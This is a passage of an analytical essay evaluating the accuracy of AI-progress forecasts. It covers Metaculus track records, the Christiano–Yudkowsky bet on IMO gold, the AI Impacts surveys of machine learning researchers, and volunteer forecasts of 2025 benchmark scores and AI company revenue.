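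$$\text{CRPS} = \int_0^1 \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{o \le x\}\right)^2 dx$$

where $F(x)$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to a result of at most $x$, and the second term is 1 if the actual result $o$ was at most $x$ and 0 otherwise.

Metaculus's main argument is that a score near 0.25 may just mean that the questions were hard. If an event really has probability $p$, a forecaster who says $p$ has an expected Brier score of

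$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would, on average, get a Brier score worse than 0.207 on questions with probabilities between about 30% and 70%. Metaculus also simulated the 64 questions as if its crowd were perfectly calibrated, and the simulated score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

The argument is correct, but it establishes less than Metaculus wanted, because the data are compatible with a mediocre crowd as well as a very good one. A tougher baseline than 50% is the share of questions that resolve "Yes". In the smaller set that started the dispute, this was 36.5%, and someone who had said 36.5% every time would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the crowd's 0.237. Nobody knew the exact share in advance, but it was easy to guess that most questions of the form "will this happen by June?" resolve "No".

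The numerical forecasts beat their baseline by 44%, against 17% for the yes/no forecasts, but their baseline is very weak because it spreads probability evenly over ranges that can cover decades. One of the Metaculus analysts told a reader that the crowd had been overconfident on the numerical AI questions where it did worst. Extremising increased the overconfidence, which helps explain why the more sophisticated Metaculus Prediction did worse than the plain median on those questions.

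The Metaculus crowd predicted AI better than chance, though only by a modest margin on yes/no questions, and did clearly worse on AI than on other subjects. The same reader noted that Metaculus had an obvious interest in the answer and asked for the data and code. The analyst pointed him to the site's public data interface and offered to share the code.

### Early forecasts and late ones

A crowd's average score over the life of a question mixes early guesses with forecasts from the last week, when the answer may be in the news. Metaculus's public track record lets users separate them. In March 2023 it gave these Brier scores for the "artificial intelligence" category:

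| Time before resolution | Questions | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 |

A year ahead, the median was no better than forecasting 50% on every question, though it scored 0.145 across all subjects. The Metaculus Prediction's apparently better scores further ahead can't be a real effect of knowing less. The rows contain different questions, because only long-running ones have a forecast from a year before. Thirteen questions are also too few to show that the weighted forecast has fixed the median's poor accuracy at that range.

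A more recent example is *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (qumeric, 2022), a Metaculus question about the International Olympiad in Informatics, which is a programming contest for high-school students. In December 2024, the median forecast was 25 February 2026, and the crowd put the chance of gold before 26 March 2025 at 25%. Metaculus resolved the question with a date of 3 February 2025. When the question ended, the median of about 40 forecasters was still 28 November 2025, almost ten months too late.

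Such cases are not enough to conclude that Metaculus always expects AI milestones too late. Questions like these resolve when the event happens, so counting only resolved questions leaves out events that are late and still pending. The informatics question, for example, could have stayed open until 2079. A fair check would also include every milestone whose median date has passed without the event.

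Late forecasts can also be accurate for reasons that have little to do with skill, especially forecasts of model releases. In December 2025 a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000, Drew reported in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* for The Information. Whether or not anyone cheated, a price two days before a release may reflect what employees know, so it is poor evidence that outsiders can predict releases.

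### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a better test, because several people and platforms made forecasts years ahead and the result surprised many forecasters. In late 2021 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued about the speed of AI progress with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone. They looked for a disagreement that would be settled soon, and found one about the Olympiad.

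Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave an 8% chance that an AI system would reach gold by the 2025 IMO, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem of one of the contests. He said that losing the bet would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%.

A Manifold user opened a market on the disagreement, Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Its later prices show how unsteady the crowd's view was:

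| Date | Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Christiano | 8% |
| February 2022 | Yudkowsky | at least 16% |
| At launch | Manifold | 58%, then 40% after one trader's bets |
| Early 2025 | Manifold | 81–85% |
| May 2025 | Manifold | 82% |
| 12 July 2025 | Manifold | 45% |
| After OpenAI's announcement | Manifold | 93% |

The launch price was much closer to the truth than either man's forecast, but I wouldn't give it much credit, because a new market's price starts where its creator sets it and traders take time to move it. The person who bet it down to 40% still thought "No" was very underpriced, but complained that the bet would lock up his money for years. He might have bet the price lower if the payoff had been sooner.

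The price jumped in July 2024, a year before the decisive contest. It rose 20 points after an article leaked the news that Google DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal level, then another 30 after DeepMind announced the result. OpenAI's reasoning models added to the optimism, and by early 2025 one trader on Manifold called 85% a "pretty crazy vibeshift" from the year before.

The price then fell by almost half just before the event. Language models had done badly on the proofs in that spring's US olympiad. One trader cited scores below 5% in the comments on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, a separate market on the 2025 contest alone, and another replied that Google's Gemini 2.5 had since got about 25%. There was also little news of any company preparing an attempt. One commenter recalled odds of about 26% in the last days. Yet Epoch AI's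 *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* pointed out before the contest that the baseline was already high, since two DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had together solved four of the six problems in 2024.

OpenAI announced on 19 July 2025 that an unreleased model had reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). According to the statement quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions, as the students did, without tools or internet access. Christiano later confirmed that he had lost the bet, and the market resolved "Yes".

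Here the late price was a worse forecast than the price six months earlier. Traders had to predict both what AI companies could do and whether they would try it and announce the result. The companies knew far more about both than the traders did.

One result is weak evidence about which of the two men is the better forecaster. Yudkowsky gave a gold medal twice the probability that Christiano did, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. If there had been no gold medal, that person should have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84. Both thought gold unlikely. Shortly before the contest, Christiano wrote that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He had mostly worried about a specialised theorem prover getting lucky in a year with easy problems, and had thought it very unlikely that a language model could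 solve the hard combinatorics problems.

### Different rules, different prices

Metaculus' own Olympiad question, *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal*, counted only open-source systems. In October 2024 the median forecast was July 2026, with the middle half of the distribution between March 2025 and October 2028. By February 2025 the median was 7 April 2026.

The median forecast of April 2026 implies about a 50% chance of gold on the problems of 2025 or earlier, even though the date falls nine months after the 2025 Olympiad. The contest takes place every July, and under the rule quoted in *I bet usd500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, only the most recent one counts, so a system could succeed on the 2025 problems at any time until the next contest. A 50% chance is quite optimistic for a question that excluded OpenAI's and Google's closed models. This reading assumes that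 forecasters had the calendar in mind, but some may just have drawn a smooth curve.

In March 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad* was 21 November 2025, and forecasters gave a 75% chance of success by 25 August 2026. This implies a chance of a little under 75% for gold on the problems of 2025 or earlier. But only 15 people had forecast, and the OpenAI model that reached gold in July 2025 wasn't publicly available then.

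The wording mattered even more on Polymarket. The headline of its market covered "any AI" that won gold by the end of 2025, but under the rules the outcome depended on two specific competitions, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize. Struct, a site that lists Polymarket trades, shows "Yes" shares selling for 0.1 cents even though AI systems had reached gold level in July. Someone who saw only the headline and the price would have concluded that AI had failed. The traders were betting on the two competitions, and they may well have been right about those.

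Before the contest, a Manifold user noticed that real-money markets stood at about 30% when Manifold was at 70%. Another user suggested that the real-money markets were probably about open-source AI. If so, the gap may reflect different questions rather than more discipline among real-money traders or more insight on Manifold.

Manifold's traders argued about the rules too. Some thought a new model should count if it reached gold on the 2024 problems without having seen them, while others insisted that the system had to be built before the contest. Christiano settled on the stricter rule for 2025. He said he would have given about 10% instead of 8% if companies could have attempted the 2025 problems until the end of the year.

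### When will general AI arrive?

Metaculus's two best-known AI questions are about the dates of the first "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system", and nobody can score the forecasts yet. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, recorded the median forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. Metaculus's list of AGI questions gave updated medians on 26 July 2026, with about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters respectively.

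| Question | October 2022 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | 2028 | August 2028 |
| First general AI system | 2040 | October 2032 |

The forecast date for weakly general AI is almost where it was, although it may have moved back and forth. The date for the first general AI system moved about eight years earlier in less than four years. Before that, it had already dropped by 15 years, to 2042, within months, as one team in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament noted in 2022. The team attributed the drop to new language and image models.

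At the end of October 2022, the superforecasters in that tournament had a median of 2060 for a similar system, and the domain experts had a median of 2046. If general AI arrives in the early 2030s, all three groups' forecasts will have been too late, with Metaculus the closest. The Metaculus forecast moved earlier either because forecasters changed their minds or because the group changed, as new people joined while AI was in the news. The shift is not evidence that the earlier dates are right.

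The rules also affect the dates. For weakly general AI, a single system has to meet four conditions:

- pass a Turing test (convincing judges in conversation that it is human) of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest last held in 2019
- score at least 90% on a test of common-sense language understanding
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college admissions test, from images of the pages
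- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play

The question resolves only when the last of its conditions is met. A system that wins Olympiad gold can already handle SAT mathematics, so further progress in mathematics hardly affects this forecast. Meeting the remaining conditions depends partly on whether anyone organises an old-fashioned Turing test or has a leading model learn a game from 1984. If the question resolves in 2028, the crowd's 2022 forecast will score very well, though perhaps for predicting when somebody would run the tests rather than when AI could pass them.

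The conditions for the first general system are harder. It must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose it as a machine, do very well on MMLU and on a set of programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. The last condition makes the date largely a forecast about robotics, so someone could expect AI to do nearly all office work by 2029 and still give a date in the 2030s.

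## Surveys of machine learning researchers

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals, whereas anyone can forecast on Metaculus. It has run the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, in which respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks and when human-level AI would arrive. Some of the task forecasts can already be compared with what AI systems do, but nobody can yet check the forecasts for human-level AI.

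### Who answers

For the 2022 survey, the organisers wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine learning conferences, in the previous year. They got 738 responses. In 2023 they added three more conferences and a journal, and found email addresses for about 20,000 authors. Of the 18,459 with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded. A journal version of the results followed in 2025.

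The fourth survey went out in December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, the organisers invited 19,874 people and got 2,052 responses, about 10%. They then removed people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. AI Impacts calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, though its own 2023 survey was much larger.

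The survey samples published authors, so it leaves out people who build AI systems without publishing. According to Portfolio, the organisers think that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. These staff are the most likely to have seen unreleased models, so the survey may miss some of the best-informed forecasts.

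Survey forecasts also depend on who responds. In 2023, researchers who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents did. A survey that reached more of them would have produced an earlier overall date, even with the same individual forecasts.

### From three answers to one curve

For each milestone, half of the respondents say in how many years they think it will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half say how likely it is to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Either way, the organisers get three points that link a number of years to a probability.

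They then fit a smooth curve to each person's three points. They use a gamma distribution, a common choice for waiting times, which gives the probability that the milestone is feasible within $t$ years as

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^{k}}\int_0^t x^{k-1}e^{-x/\theta}\,dx$$

Here $k$ sets the shape of the curve, $\theta$ stretches it over more or fewer years, and $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Suppose a respondent says 10% within 5 years, 50% within 15 and 90% within 35. A curve with $k = 2$ and $\theta = 8.9$ passes very close to all three points. It also implies a 31% chance within 10 years, a figure the respondent did not give.

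To combine the curves, the organisers average the probabilities for each year:

$$\bar{F}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F_i(t)$$

The "median" date in most reports is the year in which this average reaches 50%, which can differ from the middle respondent's own date. If three people put the chance of success by 2030 at 80%, 60% and 10%, the average is 50% and the combined date is 2030. The middle respondent puts the chance at 60% by then, so she would have reached 50% before 2030.

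Averaging gives a lot of influence to respondents who think something will never happen. The organisers enter "never" as 100 million years, which produces a curve that stays near zero. If a fifth of respondents answer this way, the rest must average 62.5% before the combined curve reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement. The published dates partly reflect those choices.

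### Eight tasks and what happened

Each respondent in 2023 estimated dates for only four of the 39 tasks, so each task has about 250 estimates. The table compares eight of the resulting dates with the evidence up to October 2026. "Early" means the task became feasible before the forecast date, and "open" means the date is still ahead and the evidence doesn't settle whether the task is feasible yet. The survey has no procedure for deciding whether a task has become feasible, so several verdicts are inferences from related achievements.

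| Task | 50% date in 2023 survey | Verdict | Who judged, or on what basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download and fine-tune a language model | by 2028 | Probably early | Inference from work that AI companies delegate |
| Build a payment-processing site from scratch | by 2028 | Probably early | Inference from the same work |
| Write a song that passes for a popular musician's new one | by 2028 | Disputed | Depends on the listeners |
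| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | by 2033 | Probably early | Inference from Olympiad gold |
| Replicate a high-quality machine learning paper | 2035 | Open | Mixed evidence on long research tasks |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2040 | Open | Date still far ahead |
| Research and write a high-quality machine learning paper | 2042 | Disputed | Reviewers at a workshop |
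| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2045 | Early, if the claim holds | The developer and a proof checker |

According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), staff at leading AI companies now delegate core research tasks to teams of AI systems, and some delegate all their coding. Such systems could very likely download an open model and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further for a particular purpose.

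The payment site is a slightly harder case because the survey requires it to be secure as well as working, and requires the AI system to build it autonomously. Engineers who delegate all their coding may still check the results and catch serious mistakes.

Music generators can already turn a written prompt into a complete recording with vocals. A test of whether the result is indistinguishable from a new Taylor Swift song could easily come out differently with casual listeners than with devoted fans.

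The Putnam is a yearly contest for undergraduates in the US and Canada. Grace and colleagues don't list it among the tasks more than ten years away, so the table gives "by 2033". They say in one place that there are four such tasks, but they list six. The Olympiad gold of 2025 was an easier standard to meet, because Olympiad contestants are still at school and about one in twelve gets gold, whereas the survey asks about matching the best Putnam entrants. The Olympiad result makes it likely, but not certain, that the Putnam milestone comes earlier than forecast.

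Whether the machine learning paper task is already feasible depends on what counts as "high-quality". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. Workshops usually accept weaker and less finished papers than the main conference does. If a workshop paper is enough, the task was feasible at least 16 years earlier than predicted, but anyone who requires a main-conference paper will need better evidence.

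Replicating a paper sounds easier, and respondents expected it seven years sooner. The best systems now complete research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from seconds in 2023. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can solve, and replicating a whole paper can involve a lot of debugging.

The largest gap between forecast and outcome may be in mathematics. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes a claim in his newsletter from the developer Physical Superintelligence that its system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, an open problem about the limits of quantum computers, on the third day of a run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted the result. Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the conjecture as mathematicians understand it, or whether a top journal would publish the proof.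 If the proof meets both standards, the task was feasible 19 years before the forecast date.

The 2022 dates were similar overall. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 of the 39 tasks in both years. The dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11. The average shift was one year earlier, which is a small change for a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

### Why the verdicts are uncertain

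Survey respondents estimate when a task will be feasible, under a generous definition. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get an AI system to do it within a year, whether or not any lab would choose to.

This makes it much easier to show that a task is feasible than that it isn't. A task that a lab demonstrates in 2026 was probably feasible in 2025, but a task may go undemonstrated just because nobody tried it. No AI company has an obvious reason to spend a year teaching a robot to wire houses, so the wiring task could become feasible long before anyone noticed.

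As with Metaculus's questions about dates, counting only the tasks that can be judged today skews the results towards forecasts that were too late. If a task was forecast for the 2040s, AI could already have done it early, but it can't be late until then.

Some tasks were already feasible when respondents were asked to forecast them. The organisers kept every task from the 2016 survey, including any they thought AI had since achieved. By the autumn of 2023, for instance, ChatGPT could arguably write the high-school history essay. A respondent who thinks a task is already done can answer "0 years", but the gamma curve fitted to the answers covers only waiting times above zero. The averaged forecast therefore always gives a future date, which makes it look as if researchers expect the task to become feasible soon.

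So a forecast date slightly after the survey isn't good evidence that researchers had overlooked what existing systems could do. The effect is too small to matter for dates in the 2040s.

### From 2060 to 2047 to 2042

The combined date for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. (AI Impacts first reported the 2022 date as 2059, then slightly changed its code and data cleaning.) The date moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey and to 2042 in the survey of December 2024, 18 years earlier than the date from two and a half years before.

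The larger sample doesn't seem to explain the change in 2023. Respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two conferences in the 2022 survey, held very similar opinions to the full sample. The timing suggests that ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed researchers' minds, although Grace and colleagues didn't ask them why.

If so, the long period of stability looks like a forecasting error. Language models improved quickly between 2016 and 2022, and researchers who fully took this into account would probably have revised their forecasts sooner. But the 2023 survey's dates aren't necessarily more accurate. It gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, so if HLMI hasn't arrived by then, that will be almost no evidence against the forecast.

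The survey also asks about full automation of labor, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The dates are much later:

| Survey | HLMI | Years away | Full automation of labor | Years away | Ratio of the waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 | 4.1 |

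In all three surveys, researchers expected full automation of labor to be about four times as far away as HLMI. Both waits shortened by about a third between 2022 and 2023, then by 20% to 25% by the end of 2024. Because both questions show nearly the same proportional change, the surveys may be a decent guide to how much researchers' expectations have moved, even though the dates depend heavily on the wording.

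### Why "tasks" and "occupations" give different dates

The gap is strange because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it's hard to see what would stop them from doing every occupation. The survey put the two questions to different people, so the answers don't show that any respondent contradicted themselves. But the groups were assigned at random, so their average answers should have been close if the questions meant the same thing to them.

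The survey's definition of HLMI covers every task, but Sarma and colleagues describe HLMI as machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. This careless definition can hide the problem, because HLMI in that sense is much easier than full automation of labor, and a long gap between the two would make sense.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several differences between the questions that might contribute:

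- Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption.
- Before the question about full automation, people date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name a job that they think will be among the last to go.
- "Occupation" may bring physical work to mind more than "task" does.
- People may think about when employers will actually replace workers, although the question asks only what is feasible.

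The question about the last job seems especially likely to affect answers. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for automating all jobs, while someone who reads "every task" may think of typical tasks and forget the hardest ones. The organisers could test this by asking some people about full automation without the preceding questions.

A smaller change in how the question is asked also moves the HLMI date. In 2023, people who named a year for each probability gave HLMI a 50% chance within 17 years, while people who gave probabilities for fixed years put the same chance at 34 years. Perhaps the fixed years, the last of which was 40 years away, made distant dates seem more reasonable. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so the organisers give them equal weight. The published date of 2047 is therefore a compromise between about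 2040 and 2057.

Wording also affects answers about risk. In 2023, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 10% when the question specified humans' inability to control AI as the cause. The second figure should not be higher, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause such an outcome.

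In the 2024 survey, the median answer to the general question also reached 10%, according to Portfolio. The median had doubled, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer with round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can double when only a few of them change their minds.

Grace and colleagues cite a much larger effect from a 2023 study by Karger and others. College graduates estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe in two ways, and their answers were nearly a million times lower when they had seen examples of the odds of other rare events. AI researchers are more used to probabilities and might not be affected as strongly.

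Portfolio mentions a study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns, and only 3% named existential risk as their main one. Someone could still think that extinction has a 10% chance and worry more about fake videos. In the 2024 survey, 83% of respondents thought that AI's effect on the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

### Are researchers poor forecasters of their own field?

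The task dates partly support this view. None of the eight verdicts above is "late", and the possible errors on mathematics and research papers are very large. Researchers also seem to have misjudged which work would be hardest to automate. When the 2023 survey asked for a job that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers. Three years later, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* argues that AI research may be automated before most other work, because it is mostly digital and has clear measures of success.

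The question about jobs is still unresolved. A respondent might have reasoned that people will need AI researchers until everything else is automated, and nothing since 2023 has refuted that reasoning.

The eight tasks are also a weak test of skill. A 50% date gives a task an even chance of becoming feasible sooner, so even a good forecaster should see many tasks become feasible early. A proper test would add up the probabilities that the combined curves gave to all 39 tasks for the end of 2026, then compare the total with the number of tasks that a panel of judges found feasible by then. If the total were 12 and the judges found 25, researchers would clearly have underestimated progress, although the tasks are too closely related to count as 39 separate pieces of evidence.

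AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament underestimated benchmark scores, but by less than superforecasters did. So researchers may forecast AI poorly and still do better than the alternatives. We can't tell from the survey, because nobody put the same 39 questions to superforecasters or compared the researchers' predicted dates with a simple trend.

Another objection is that respondents may not be typical. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. If so, the bias hasn't been strong enough to make the task forecasts too early. The organisers tried to limit bias by keeping the invitations vague, so that people with strong views on AI risk wouldn't be especially likely to take part. They also offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another, then extended the offer to everyone because the paid group responded much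 more often.

Korzekwa and his co-authors report in the journal version that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This suggests that the respondents were representative in the characteristics that the organisers could look up for everyone they contacted. It is weaker evidence about opinions, because nobody knows what the other 85% think. A response rate of 15% is normal for such a large survey, but the respondents' opinions may still be unrepresentative.

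Respondents received the $50 for taking part, whatever they answered. The survey is also anonymous, so the accuracy of a forecast can't affect a researcher's reputation. The survey may therefore underestimate how well the same people could forecast in a tournament.

A common objection is that surveys measure opinion, not forecasting skill. Grace and colleagues similarly caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and that nobody should treat their predictions as a reliable guide to the truth. The objection is right for questions about how much society should prioritise safety research.

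Treating the survey answers as only a record of opinion works less well for dates. "2047" is a forecast, and people cite it because they think researchers know something about when HLMI will arrive. Grace and her co-authors also think researchers are among the people best placed to make educated guesses. A date that only records opinion can't be wrong, but it isn't much use for planning.

Better questions would make forecasting skill easier to measure. The repeated panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* forecasts, among other things, a specific time horizon for the end of 2026, which someone can score a few months later. The older surveys could still become more useful, since AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers and anyone can recalculate the curves. They still need a panel of judges to decide which of the 39 tasks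 a leading lab could do today.

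## One-year forecasts for 2025 and 2026 by volunteers and expert panels

Questions about the end of the next year, with written rules for deciding the answers, are much easier to score than researchers' dates for 39 tasks. AI Digest, a website of AI explainers and demonstrations, put eight such questions to volunteers at the end of 2024. It worked with the AI Futures Project, which later wrote *AI 2027*. Five of the questions were about the best score on a benchmark by 31 December 2025. The other three were about OpenAI's risk ratings, the revenue of three AI companies and public concern.

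### The volunteers

Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) ran the survey for *AI 2025 Forecasts* from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering the data. They advertised it on Twitter, through a mailing list and among their own contacts, so they mostly reached people who already followed AI closely.

Epoch AI analysed the results with the organisers. The respondents were probably the group most likely to overestimate AI progress in 2025. Most were fairly new to the field: 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, while the published researchers who answered AI Impacts at about the same time had a combined date of 2042. The gap is partly due to different definitions, because AI Digest asked about every cognitive task but left out physical work. Three-quarters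 of the volunteers gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would turn out extremely badly for humanity.

### Five benchmarks

| Benchmark | What it tests | Record at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Contest problems in computer security | 35% | 62% | 82% |
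| OSWorld | Everyday tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The volunteers predicted very large gains for the year, but four of their five median forecasts were still too low, two of them only slightly.

RE-Bench comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 matches an engineer's reference solution. The median expert in METR's tests scored 0.66 in eight hours, and the 90th percentile was 1.22. So the volunteers expected AI to rise within a year from roughly a typical expert's score to nearly that of the best experts, and it did. However, the result of 1.13 covers only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks that one or two models METR hadn't tested might have scored higher. Metaculus' *What will be the best normalized score achieved*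 (2024), a copy of the question, attracted only 16 forecasters, whose estimate of 0.933 was too low.

The largest miss was on Cybench. Epoch AI identified two likely mistakes from the few dozen written explanations. Some respondents reasoned that the benchmark looked hard instead of extrapolating from past scores. Others expected companies to keep high scores quiet, because a model that does well on Cybench may also be good at attacking computers. Outdated information probably contributed as well, since the organisers gave the record as 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% with OpenAI's o1 model. Someone who expected a gain of 27 points would have forecast 72% instead of 62% if given the higher figure, which would have halved the error.

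SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark where the volunteers guessed too high. They argued that its problems suited reasoning models, that companies competed hard on it, and that scores usually rise fast once they pass the middle of the range. Epoch AI finds these arguments sensible and is slightly puzzled that the top score reached only 80.9%. Faulty problems in the benchmark may have held scores down, though Epoch AI doubted this at the time.

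The forecasts were probably too high partly because some respondents started from the 71.7% that OpenAI had reported for its new model o3. That score was the best of five attempts at each problem, but Binksmith and colleagues counted only single attempts, for which the December record was 62%. A respondent who expected a 16-point gain would have forecast 78% if they had started from 62%, instead of 88%. *AI 2027* also started from 72% and guessed too high, as AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* acknowledges.

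Epoch AI first put the OSWorld result at 66.3% and called the forecast fairly close. The corrected result is 72.6%, almost 13 points above the forecast and about the same as the 72.4% that computer science students scored on the original tasks. Volunteers with low forecasts had thought that the tasks needed good vision, a weakness of language models, but a program can do much of OSWorld without looking at the screen. Scores from different months are hard to compare because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025 and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages.

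### Before and after o3

The median FrontierMath forecast of 40% looks like the best percentage forecast in the table because it combines one group whose forecasts were generally too low with another whose forecasts were generally too high. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, partway through the survey, and its reported score raised the record from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10 points above it afterwards.

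About a third of the respondents had answered before the announcement. If the survey had closed just before it, the FrontierMath forecast would have been the worst of the five. Hypermind's forecast for MATH in 2022 was unlucky because Google published Minerva on the day the question closed.

Epoch AI calls the later forecasts a slight overreaction to o3. That seems fair, although they had about a third of the error of forecasts made too early to take o3 into account. The later forecasters also started from a misleading figure, because the 24% came from OpenAI's tests, while the final ruling used Epoch AI's, which gave o3 only about 18.7%. That difference accounts for perhaps five of the ten points.

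Epoch AI's reviewer made a bigger mistake. In May 2025 he expected a score clearly above 50% and considered 75% a reasonable forecast, since about three-quarters of the problems are at undergraduate or graduate level. But the difficulty levels didn't separate the problems AI could solve from those it couldn't. Models can also guess some answers from an informal argument, without fully solving the problem.

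### $16 billion and $30.4 billion

For the revenue question, forecasters predicted the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion. The result was $30.4 billion, 1.9 times the forecast.

Respondents who confused annualised revenue with revenue for the whole year would have guessed too low, but few seem to have done so. Of the 33 who explained their forecasts, nine clearly meant annualised revenue, two clearly meant revenue for the whole year, and 22 didn't make clear which they meant.

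A second possible cause is that the organisers gave an out-of-date starting total. They said $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, while the actual total in December was about $6.4 billion. If respondents simply multiplied the number in front of them, the error has two parts:

$$\frac{30.4}{16}\approx\frac{6.4}{4.7}\times\frac{4.75}{3.4}\approx 1.36\times 1.40$$

On this reading, the old starting total explains about half of the error, and growth explains the other half. Revenue multiplied by 4.75 during 2025, but the median forecast was only 3.4 times the starting total.

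But the survey gave the date of the OpenAI figure. A respondent who noticed it and allowed for 16 months of growth at 2.5 times a year would also have forecast $16 billion. The newer total of $6.4 billion would have given her the same answer, since 6.4 × 2.5 is 16. So the old total explains at most half of the error and perhaps none of it. Epoch AI also attributes most of the error to the growth respondents assumed. Many had extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, which gives at most $19.2 billion even from $6.4 billion.

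Extrapolating OpenAI's and Anthropic's earlier revenue growth would have given a forecast much closer to the result than the volunteers' median. According to the survey materials from Binksmith and colleagues, OpenAI's revenue had grown from $1.3 billion in October 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, a rate of 3.4 times a year. Anthropic's had grown from $100 million in September 2023 to a projected $1 billion at the end of 2024, or about six times a year. At these rates, OpenAI would have reached about $18 billion and Anthropic about $6 billion by the end of 2025, a total of $24 billion before adding anything for xAI. The volunteers had some reason for caution, however, because OpenAI's revenue had grown by only 6% between June and August 2024.

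Epoch AI suggests that the volunteers were worse at forecasting AI's effects in the world than benchmark scores partly because they had less data to extrapolate. That can't be the main reason they underestimated revenue, because the data they had supported a higher forecast.

### Risk ratings and public concern

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 2023 rated the danger from its models before any safeguards as low, medium, high or critical in four areas. The volunteers estimated the probability that each rating would rise by the end of 2025.

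| Area | Rise in the rating | Median probability | Ruling |
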